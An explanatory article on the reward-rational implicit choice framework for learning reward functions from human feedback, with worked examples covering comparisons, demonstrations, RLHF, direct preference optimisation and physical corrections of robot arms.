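# Reward-rational implicit choice: a unifying model of human feedback

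## How the framework turns feedback into a choice

Reward-rational implicit choice is a framework from robotics and machine learning for inferring what a person wants from what that person does. It assumes that all feedback is a choice. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside, switches the robot off or gives it an instruction could have done something else, and people tend to choose what leads to robot behaviour they like. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out the framework and fitted nine kinds of feedback from earlier research into it. The word "implicit" covers cases in which nobody shows the person a list of options. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, even if nobody presented that as an option.

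Researchers still build on the framework, usually calling it reward-rational choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites it for the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's preferences between outputs.

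### Why learn a reward function

A trajectory is a possible sequence of states and actions. For a robot crossing a room, it records where the robot is at each step and how it moves next. A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. A planning algorithm can then search for the trajectory with the highest number, so supplying a reward function specifies the task.

Another way to specify a task is to have the robot copy a person's movements. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), preferred the reward function because it is more compact and transfers better to new situations. If someone moves the furniture, the robot can compute a new path from the same reward function, while a copied path may now run into a chair.

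Reward functions are hard to write by hand, mostly because they must specify trade-offs in situations the designer has not considered. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that should move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. Raising the weight on efficiency may make the arm move more smoothly in one setting but pass too close to the person in another. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a hand-written reward function as one piece of evidence about the intended reward, and look for more evidence in what people do.

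Learning the reward does not remove the difficulty. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that rewards that fit one environment often fail in another. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written.

### The choice set and the grounding

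Suppose a robot can cross a room by going OVER a rug or AROUND it, or it can HALT. Its owner may or may not care about the rug. If the owner does not care, OVER is best because it is the shorter route.

| Trajectory | Reward if the rug matters | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| OVER | −1 | 2 |
| AROUND | 1 | 1 |
| HALT | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a complete reward function. The learner, meaning the robot or AI system that infers the reward, knows both columns and has to find out which one describes the owner. It starts at even odds. (Jeon and colleagues illustrate their own paper with a larger version, a grid world in which the reward has three weights: for avoiding the rug, for not getting it dirty and for reaching the goal.)

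To use a piece of feedback, the learner first needs a choice set, the options it treats the person as choosing from. The set is explicit if someone showed the person the options, as when the owner watches two recorded crossings and picks the better one. It is implicit if the learner only assumes the options, as when it treats a demonstration of a task as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated.

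Jeon and colleagues see a trade-off in using an implicit set of options. The learner benefits from the person's own search through far more possibilities than anyone could put on a screen. But nobody observes the set, so the learner may assume the wrong one and draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises a computational objection, arguing that demonstrations, read literally, require a very large and possibly infinite set of options, so the model can't be applied directly in many settings.

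The learner also needs a way to score the options. A reward function assigns numbers to trajectories, but much feedback is not a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the sentence "Do not go over the water", which has no reward by itself. They therefore use a grounding, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. When the owner compares two crossings, each option is already a trajectory, so the grounding leaves it unchanged. Pressing a stop button maps to the trajectory in which the robot does what it has done so far and then stays put, while not pressing it maps to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The learner can then treat a press of the button as a comparison between these two trajectories.

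### The choice formula

Write r for a reward function, C for the choice set and c for an option in it. Let R(c) be the reward, under r, of the trajectory to which c grounds. If c grounds to a distribution over trajectories, R(c) is the expected reward, that is, the average over the distribution. The framework gives the probability that the person chooses c as

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)),

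where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose distribution over energy states has the same form. The number β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option approaches certainty.

Under the formula, the odds of a person choosing one option over another equal the exponential of β times the difference in the options' rewards. With β = 1, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 2 gives about 7.4 to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the odds, so choices give information only about differences in reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the learner cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

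Expected rewards matter when an option doesn't fully determine the robot's behaviour. Suppose one of the owner's options makes the robot equally likely to go OVER or AROUND. If the rug matters, the two rewards are −1 and 1, so the option's expected reward is 0. If the rug doesn't matter, the expected reward is 1.5. The formula takes this average before the exponential, so the modelled person values a gamble at its mean, with no extra dislike of the chance that the robot ends up on the rug.

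Jeon and colleagues call a type of feedback a reward-rational choice if, given a grounding, this formula can model it as a choice from an explicit or implicit set. The definition is fairly permissive, since it requires a choice set and a grounding but no evidence that people have those options in mind when they act.

### From a choice to a posterior

Each choice is an observation, and Bayes' rule turns it into an updated set of probabilities over reward functions, the posterior:

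P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z.

P(r) is the probability the learner gave to r beforehand. Z is the numerator summed over all candidate reward functions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let the owner see OVER and AROUND and pick AROUND, with β = 1.

- If the rug matters, the rewards are 1 for AROUND and −1 for OVER. The probability of picking AROUND is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 2.718 / 3.086 = 0.881.
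- If the rug does not matter, the rewards are 1 for AROUND and 2 for OVER. The probability is e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.718 / 10.107 = 0.269.
- From even odds, the posterior probability that the rug matters is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269) = 0.766.

AROUND has a reward of 1 under both hypotheses, so all of the evidence about the rug comes from the option the owner rejected. If the choice had been between AROUND and HALT, the owner would have picked AROUND with probability 0.731 under either hypothesis, and the learner's belief would have stayed at 0.5. The same trajectory can therefore change the learner's belief a lot or not at all, depending on the other options in the choice set.

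Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward function under the posterior. At even odds that the rug matters, OVER has an average reward of 0.5 and AROUND has 1, so the robot goes around even before getting any feedback. If the owner picks AROUND, the average reward of OVER falls to about −0.3, and the robot has more reason to go around. If the owner instead picks OVER, the probability that the rug matters drops to 0.140, the average reward of OVER rises to 1.58, and the robot crosses the rug.

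The arithmetic is easy with two candidate reward functions, but realistic problems have a continuum of them, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the exact posterior is often out of reach. Researchers approximate it or use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. In recent work, that estimate is usually the weights of a neural network. A single estimate takes less computation but discards the uncertainty, which can be large. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

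### Infinite beta

As β goes to infinity, the probability of every option except the best falls to zero. A choice then amounts to a set of inequalities. The learner keeps exactly those reward functions for which

R(c) ≥ R(c′) for every option c′ in C,

and discards the rest. In the rug example, picking AROUND over OVER requires AROUND to have at least the reward of OVER. That holds if the rug matters (1 against −1) and fails if it does not (1 against 2), so the probability that the rug matters goes from 0.5 straight to 1.

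A linear reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the number of steps on the rug and the length of the path. With such a reward, each inequality cuts the space of possible weights along a flat surface and removes one side. Larian and colleagues use this to put different kinds of feedback on one scale, since all four kinds they study reduce to such inequalities in the limit. Jeon and colleagues used inequalities rather than the full posterior in their robot-arm case study and in their experiments on choosing which feedback to ask for.

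A learner that assumes infinite β cannot recover from an owner's mistake. An owner with β = 1 who does not care about the rug will still pick AROUND about 27 percent of the time, and the learner will then permanently rule out the correct reward function. The inequalities are also too lenient, because a reward function that gives every trajectory zero satisfies all of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) pointed out this problem in earlier methods. With β = 1, the all-zero function gives the owner's choice of AROUND a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.881 for the function on which the rug matters, so each such choice makes the all-zero function less likely relative to the other.

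### Why an exponential

Plenty of other formulas would make better options more likely. Jeon and colleagues justify theirs by starting from an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that people satisfice: they take an option that is good enough and do not hunt for the best one. To turn this into mathematics, they assume that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε (epsilon):

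expected reward = max R − ε.

Many patterns of choice satisfy this condition. To pick one, Jeon and colleagues apply the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p · log p over the options, and it is largest when all options are equally likely. Under the principle, a modeller chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what is known, because any other would add a further assumption.

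In each row below, the rug matters, all three trajectories are available, and the owner's expected reward is 0.575, which is 0.425 short of the best. The figures are subject to rounding.

| Pattern of choice | AROUND | HALT | OVER | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes over the rug | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Never halts | 0.788 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.52 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |

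The first two patterns assume that the owner rules out one of the options, which the average does not show. The third has the highest entropy of all patterns with this average.

The general proof takes a few lines. Maximise the entropy subject to two conditions, that the expected reward is max R − ε and that the probabilities sum to 1. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition and call the first one β. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability p(c) to zero gives

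log p(c) = β · R(c) + constant,

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β · R(c)), which is the choice formula. The expected reward rises steadily with β as long as the options differ in reward, so each shortfall ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

The shortfall is largest when the person always picks the worst option, and it then equals the maximum reward minus the minimum reward. (Jeon and colleagues print the minimum minus the maximum, which would make it negative.) In the three-option rug example, the shortfall ranges from 0 to 2. As it approaches 0, β goes to infinity. Random choice gives a shortfall of 1, where β = 0. As the shortfall approaches 2, β goes to minus infinity and the person reliably picks the worst option.

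This derivation doesn't show that people behave this way. Maximum entropy is a rule about what to assume when the average is all one knows, and the derivation uses no observations of people's choices. If people err in a particular direction, such as by taking whichever option they saw first, the model of them is wrong even though the mathematics is correct.

Boltzmann-rationality is also less close to Simon's satisficing than Jeon and colleagues suggest when they call the two equivalent. A satisficer who accepts only options worth at least 0.5 never sends the robot over a rug that matters, while the Boltzmann-rational owner in the table does so 9 percent of the time. The equivalence holds for a person whose choices are good enough on average, which is a weaker requirement than Simon's.

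The derivation also does not support treating β as a constant, although *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a fixed β as standard practice. The derivation fixes the shortfall ε, so β changes from one choice to the next if the gap between the rewards changes. With only OVER and AROUND to choose from, a shortfall of 0.238 corresponds to β = 1 if the rug matters and to β = 1.16 if it does not.

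### Where the parts came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the two-option version of the formula in the late 1920s for rating chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to taste tests, where people judge more easily if they try only a few samples at a time. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item i a positive worth πᵢ and sets the probability of preferring i to j at πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Replacing each worth with exp(β · R) gives the choice formula for two options.

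In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce used a single axiom to extend the model to sets of any size. As stated in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the axiom is that the probability of choosing an item from a smaller set equals its probability in the full set divided by the total probability, also in the full set, of the smaller set's members. For example, the relative odds of AROUND and HALT stay the same whether or not OVER is available. The axiom holds exactly when every item has a worth and people choose items with probability proportional to their worth. For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

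*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) adds two assumptions to the axiom to connect worth to reward: the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, and the better option is always more likely. With three options a, b and c, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. Since differences in value add while odds multiply, the odds must be an exponential function of the difference, because the exponential is the only increasing function that turns sums into products. Pitis offers this as a standard for how an artificial agent ought to choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe people. Pitis notes that the axiom breaks down when some options are near-duplicates.

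Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour, introduced the exponential to robotics. Ramachandran and Amir treated an expert's actions as evidence about the reward function. They assumed that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward it could lead to, and used Bayes' rule to compute a posterior. A parameter for confidence in the expert served as β. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths. The two versions can assign different probabilities to the same route. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, the action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the whole-path model gives each route a third. Jeon and colleagues use whole paths in their main formula and mention the action version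 as a variant.

Ziebart and colleagues also derived their exponential from maximum entropy in 2008, but under a different condition from the one Jeon and colleagues used in 2020. The 2008 model had to match the average features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway, and the derivation produced the reward weights as Lagrange multipliers. The 2020 derivation takes the reward as given and limits how far the person falls short of the maximum.

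The exponential, the Bayesian update and the use of maximum entropy all existed before 2020. Jeon and colleagues contributed the general recipe of naming the options and grounding each one in robot behaviour, so that the same formula covers feedback that researchers had been handling with separate methods. They found that nobody had spelled out how a robot might learn a reward from the off switch. The common formula also lets a learner multiply together the evidence from different kinds of feedback. It led them to the meta-choice, the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give, which they had not seen used as evidence before. Comparisons and demonstrations fitted the formula as they were, but Jeon and colleagues had to alter the original methods for praise and punishment, and for inferences from the state in which people leave a room, before it applied.

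## Comparisons and demonstrations

Comparisons and demonstrations are the simplest cases for the choice formula because their options are already trajectories. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories they can see. A demonstration, such as guiding a robot's arm through a motion, counts as a choice from every trajectory the person could have shown.

### The two likelihoods

Write ξ (xi) for a trajectory. A person who compares ξ₁ with ξ₂ picks ξ₁ with probability

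P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β · R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β · R(ξ₁)) + exp(β · R(ξ₂))].

A person who gives a demonstration shows ξ₁ with probability

P(ξ₁ | r) = exp(β · R(ξ₁)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ)),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Only the denominators differ. If just two trajectories are possible, the formulas coincide, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out. They also derive the comparison formula from the demonstration formula using Luce's axiom, under which the long denominator cancels.

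In the rug example, the owner can pick AROUND in a comparison with OVER, or demonstrate AROUND when OVER and HALT are also available.

| Feedback | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it does not | Belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks AROUND over OVER | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.766 |
| Demonstrates AROUND | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.731 |

The demonstration is weaker evidence than the comparison, even though the owner passed up more options. AROUND has the same reward under both hypotheses, so the evidence depends only on the ratio of the denominators. The denominators for the comparison are 10.107 and 3.086, a ratio of 3.28. The demonstration also includes HALT as an option, which adds 1 to both denominators and lowers the ratio to 2.72.

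The owner's mistakes explain the drop. An owner with β = 1 who cares about the rug halts the robot 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for an owner who doesn't care. HALT therefore lowers the probability of AROUND more when the owner cares about the rug. Averaged over everything the owner might do, the comparison gives the learner 0.30 bits of the 1 bit it needs to be certain whether the owner cares, and the demonstration gives 0.28.

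If a person is perfectly rational, a larger choice set cannot weaken the evidence from a given choice, because each extra option only adds an inequality that the reward must satisfy. A larger set can also include contrasts that nobody thought to show. In the grid world that Jeon and colleagues use, both paths in the comparison end at the goal, so the answer gives no evidence of how much the person values reaching it. The demonstration does give such evidence, because the person could have shown paths that miss the goal.

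Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested both kinds of feedback with simulated people. On three small grid worlds, they gave a learner either 64 comparisons or a single demonstration, then trained an agent on the learned reward. They scored the agent from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an agent trained on the true reward. The demonstration scored higher than the comparisons on two grids (80.4 against 59.2, and 95.0 against 80.0) and lower on the third (46.5 against 78.3). Maps of the learned rewards may explain the mixed results, since demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left large areas uncertain. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid but sometimes led the learner to give a high reward to places that agents merely pass through often.

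### Computing the demonstration's denominator

A robot that makes 20 moves, each in one of four directions, has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves. For a robot arm that moves continuously, the sum in the denominator becomes an integral over all feasible motions. The learner must also recompute the denominator for every reward function it considers. It can't leave the denominator out, because it could then make any demonstration look more probable by raising every reward. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes this denominator as the main computational challenge of the method.

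In small problems with discrete states, the learner can compute the sum exactly. Many paths pass through the same state and continue in the same way, so the learner can store one running total per state and step instead of listing every path. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives such a procedure for paths of varying length. With these running totals, the 20-move problem on a grid of 100 cells takes about 8,000 additions.

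Larger problems require approximations. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function. The exponential of that function is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. This is fast but accounts only for trajectories similar to the demonstrated one. If the robot's owner demonstrates AROUND, the approximation includes slightly wider and narrower detours but may leave out OVER because it is too different.

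Researchers can also estimate the denominator by sampling. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses importance sampling, in which the learner draws trajectories from some convenient distribution q and averages

exp(β · R(ξ)) / q(ξ).

Dividing by q corrects for the learner drawing some trajectories more often than others. If the learner draws the three crossings with equal probability and the rug doesn't matter, each draw of OVER contributes 22.2 to the average, each AROUND 8.2 and each HALT 3, and over many draws the average approaches the correct 11.1. But a small sample might contain AROUND and HALT equally often and OVER not at all. The estimate would then be 5.6 whether or not the rug matters, and the demonstration would leave the learner's belief at 0.5.

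The sample therefore has to include the high-reward trajectories, and finding them is a planning problem. *Diversity in Action* notes that sampling methods generally have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in each round of reward learning.

### When chance decides part of the trajectory

The demonstration formula assumes that the person picks a whole trajectory, which is impossible if the outcome of an action is random. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give an example in which a person can take a safe path to a goal worth 1 or try a shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Its expected reward is −49.5, so someone who knows the odds has good reason to avoid it.

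Multiplying each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events extends the formula, but the result overestimates how often people who take risks are lucky. With β = 1 and no discounting of later rewards, the safe path gets a weight of e, a lucky shortcut e/2 and an unlucky shortcut practically nothing. The extended formula therefore predicts that people take the shortcut about a third of the time and that almost every shortcut they take is lucky.

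A learner using the formula would draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose the learner thinks the trap is equally likely to be worth −100 or 0, and then sees someone take the shortcut and reach the goal. The person's willingness to risk the trap is strong evidence that it is harmless. Yet the formula raises the probability of the −100 trap from 0.5 to 0.53, because it assumes that people who take the shortcut never end up in a trap that bad.

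The fix is to treat each action as a separate choice and score it by the expected value of what follows. Taking the shortcut then has a value of −49.5 if the trap is worth −100, and 0.5 if the trap is worth 0. A learner that sees someone take the shortcut concludes that the trap is almost certainly not worth −100, whether or not the person was lucky. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this principle as causal, because an action cannot depend on later states.

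With β = 1, the method that Gleave and Toyer describe uses three equations, in which s is a state and a an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The learner computes both backwards from the last step, where nothing follows. V is a "soft" maximum of the action values, which is higher than the value of the best action because the other actions also add to it.

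This credit makes the action-by-action model agree with the whole-path model when the outcomes of actions aren't random, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. If three routes are each worth R and two of them share their first turn, that turn has a soft value of R + log 2. The person therefore takes it with odds of 2 to 1, and each route has a probability of one third. In Ramachandran and Amir's older version, the value of an action assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, so the second route adds nothing to the shared turn's value. Baur and colleagues still use the older version for demonstrations. Larian and colleagues also treat a demonstration as a series of action choices, each made in a particular state.

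The soft values correct for chance, but the learner has to know how likely each outcome is and redo the backward calculation for every candidate reward function. Gleave and Toyer explain that the methods that scale to simulated robots with continuous movement avoid this by assuming that nothing is random. Those methods therefore lose the correction for chance.

### Preference training of language models

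Developers of language models use the comparison formula to train reward models, which are neural networks that score a response to a prompt. A labeller reads two responses and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each response is a trajectory, built up from tokens, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. As Zeng and colleagues set out, training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

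−log [1 / (1 + exp(R(loser) − R(winner)))].

The expression in square brackets is the comparison formula with β = 1. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

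Because the denominator is short, developers can also skip the reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Given a reward function and this penalty, the best language model gives each response a probability equal to its earlier probability times an exponential of its reward, divided by a sum over all possible responses. That sum has too many terms to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the labellers' choices.

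A comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the risk with an example of three possible answers, in which labellers compare only the first two and always prefer the first. Direct preference optimisation then allows a model that puts most of its probability on the third answer, which the original model never gave.

Pooling comparisons from several labellers causes a different problem, because the formula assumes a single reward function. Zeng and colleagues describe three people with consistent but different rankings. Two of the three prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3 and two prefer 3 to 1. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

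Developers usually handle demonstrations differently, by training the model to imitate them without learning a reward. Zeng and colleagues describe an alternative that learns a reward by treating each demonstrated response as preferred to the model's own responses.

### Ranking demonstrations above the learner's own attempts

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* builds a general method on a similar idea. It criticizes the original demonstration formula for its huge choice set, which the new method is meant to avoid. The original formula also has no natural way to record that one demonstration is better than another, or that a demonstration shows what to avoid.

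The method, called LEOPARD, uses only trajectories that the learner has actually observed, either from the person or from the agent's own attempts. It turns feedback into rankings, and for each ranked trajectory ξ it computes

exp(β · R(ξ)) / [exp(β · R(ξ)) + Σ exp(β · R(ξ′))],

where the sum runs over the observed trajectories that rank below ξ. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole ranking. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent has done, and bad demonstrations below it. A comparison is a ranking of two trajectories, so its formula stays the same.

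In the rug example, the effect of demonstrating AROUND now depends on what the robot has already tried. If it has tried only OVER, the learner's belief that the rug matters rises to 0.766, as in the comparison. If it has tried only HALT, the belief stays at 0.5, and if it has tried both, the belief rises to 0.731. As the agent trains, LEOPARD adds its new trajectories to the rankings and updates the reward function.

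The rankings assume that the agent's trajectories are worse than the demonstrations. This stops being true once the agent becomes as good as the demonstrator. It was also a problem for bad demonstrations in Cliff Walking, one of the test environments, because the agent's own attempts could be just as bad. The researchers therefore ranked the good demonstrations above both the bad ones and the agent's attempts, but did not rank the attempts against the bad demonstrations.

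The experiments compared LEOPARD with two other methods in four simulated environments, using computer-generated feedback and 16 runs per setting. The other methods were an adversarial imitation method and a standard approach that first learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy, then refines it with comparisons if any are available. The table gives the average final reward under the true reward function for LEOPARD and for the better of the other two methods at its best setting.

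| Environment | LEOPARD, both kinds of feedback | Best rival, both kinds | LEOPARD, demonstrations only | Best rival, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5650 | 1540 | 5020 | 1790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | 580 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −34 | −100 |
| Ant | 2630 | 150 | 3000 | 1780 |

LEOPARD outperformed the other methods in every test with both kinds of feedback, mostly by a wide margin. With demonstrations alone, another method scored higher on Cliff Walking, although the difference is within the noise. The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs with extremely low rewards. With demonstrations alone, this removed 3 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and none of the other method's, so the published average overstates LEOPARD's performance.

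The researchers also varied the types of feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant. Good demonstrations alone worked best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and an even mix of demonstrations and comparisons worked best on Half Cheetah. On Cliff Walking, the mixture of all feedback types is described as the best in the paper's text, but in its table that mixture scored 514, while good and bad demonstrations without comparisons scored 883. Comparisons alone were never the best, and on Cliff Walking they scored −252, compared with 580 for good demonstrations alone.

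## Physical corrections and improved trajectories

Pushing a moving robot arm changes its position at one moment, and the learner must infer which path the person wanted. This is the first kind of feedback Jeon and colleagues describe that has both an implicit choice set and a grounding that changes the option. The choice set contains every push the person could have given at that moment, and the grounding turns each push into a complete path.

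### Spreading a push along the path

Write ξ_R for the path the robot had planned, t for the time of the push and Δq for the change the push makes to the arm's position. The push grounds to the path ξ that solves

minimise ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A

subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T) and ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq.

The new path keeps the old start and end, passes through the point the person moved the arm to, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old path. The matrix A defines how closeness is measured.

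Suppose a path has five waypoints at height 0, and a person pushes the middle one up to height 1. The ends stay at 0, so only the heights of the second and fourth waypoints, h₂ and h₄, are still to be determined.

- Plain distance adds up the squared movement of each waypoint: h₂² + 1 + h₄². The sum is smallest when h₂ and h₄ are 0, which gives the path 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.
- A measure that couples neighbouring points adds up the squared differences between their movements: h₂² + (1 − h₂)² + (1 − h₄)² + h₄². This sum is smallest when h₂ and h₄ are 0.5, which gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.

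*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes the first result as teleporting a single waypoint. It uses the second measure, which penalises changes in velocity. Penalising changes in acceleration instead gives a rounder bump, with values 0, 0.67, 1, 0.67 and 0.

The measure affects what the robot learns. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions. Under the first, the person wants the arm high, and the reward is the total height of the waypoints. Under the second, the person wants fast motion, and the reward is the sum of the squared steps between waypoints. For simplicity, assume the person can only push the middle waypoint up by 1 or leave it alone, and that β = 1.

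| Grounding of the push | Total height | Sum of squared steps | Belief that the person wants height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

From even odds, the same push makes the learner lean towards speed under plain distance and towards height under the coupled measure. The learner's beliefs also depend on the choice set. If the person could also have pushed the waypoint down by 1, the belief that they want height becomes 0.59 under plain distance and 0.67 under the coupled measure. The upward push now favours height in both cases because a downward push would have served someone who wanted speed equally well.

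### Learning while the task is under way

Roboticists traditionally treated a person's push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common method, the arm yields like a spring and then returns to its planned path. If the robot carries a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep pushing it down until the task ends. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey et al., 2017) argued that people usually push because the robot is doing something wrong, so the robot should revise its reward function and replan the rest of the motion.

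Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's distance from the table. Write θ for the weights and Φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a path. The probability that the person intends the path ξ_H is then proportional to

exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

The second term represents the person's effort. Jeon and colleagues leave it out, which changes what the learner infers from a small push. Without the term, a person who moves the mug down by 5 centimetres could just as easily have moved it by 20, so the learner counts the smaller move as evidence against the larger one. Including the term allows for the possibility that the person wanted to push less.

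Computing the denominator over all possible pushes would take too long while someone is holding the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate it around the robot's current path and keep a single best estimate of the weights. With a bell-shaped prior around the initial weights, this leads to a short update rule:

new θ = old θ + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)],

where α sets the size of the step. If the pushed path has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up. In the five-waypoint example with α = 0.1, the plain grounding adds 0.1 to the weight on height and 0.2 to the weight on squared steps. The coupled grounding adds 0.2 and 0.1.

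Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a robot arm with seven joints. The robot started with a wrong objective for carrying a cup, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or steer it away from a laptop. They attempted each task twice with the robot learning and twice with it using impedance control. The researchers set the correct objective themselves, showed participants the desired path and asked them to intervene as little as possible.

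Learning reduced the total force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29), the time they spent pushing (F = 75.52) and the deviation from the desired behaviour (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. Participants also rated the two robots on a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more agreement.

| Statement | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
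| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| The robot's response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are significant, but the last is not. The comparison robot could not learn at all, so the experiment shows that learning from pushes helps but does not test this grounding against others. The learning robot also had an easy problem, because it already knew the two features that mattered in each task: velocity and the one the participant had to correct.

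### Pushes that change too much

With more features, a single push usually changes several at once. Someone who moves a mug closer to the table may also tilt it by accident, and the update rule then adjusts the weight on tilt as well. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that people mean to change one feature at a time. Their revised learner picks the feature that best accounts for the push, roughly the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. A person can still change two features by pushing at different moments.

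According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), this rule reduces unintended learning. However, it cannot separate features that always change together. For example, dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person move the objects instead while the robot repeats the same motion. In the framework's terms, the options become arrangements of the scene, and the grounding maps each arrangement to the same motion performed in it.

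They tested this in a scene where the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. Given examples of moving the robot, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. Given examples of moving the laptop, one model came close to the correct answer. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary users would make such helpful edits to a scene.

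Another simplification is to treat each push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that people often need several connected corrections to convey what they want, and that a robot misses information if it learns from them one at a time. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) moves further from the framework by using corrections only to find the directions in which a robot's movements may change, and a separate task reward to determine the change.

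### Better than before, but not necessarily best

A person can also correct a robot by giving it an improved path. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked users only for a path slightly better than the robot's current one, because demonstrating the best motion of a many-jointed arm is hard. For example, if a robot plans to carry a knife close to a flower, the user can move one waypoint further from the flower.

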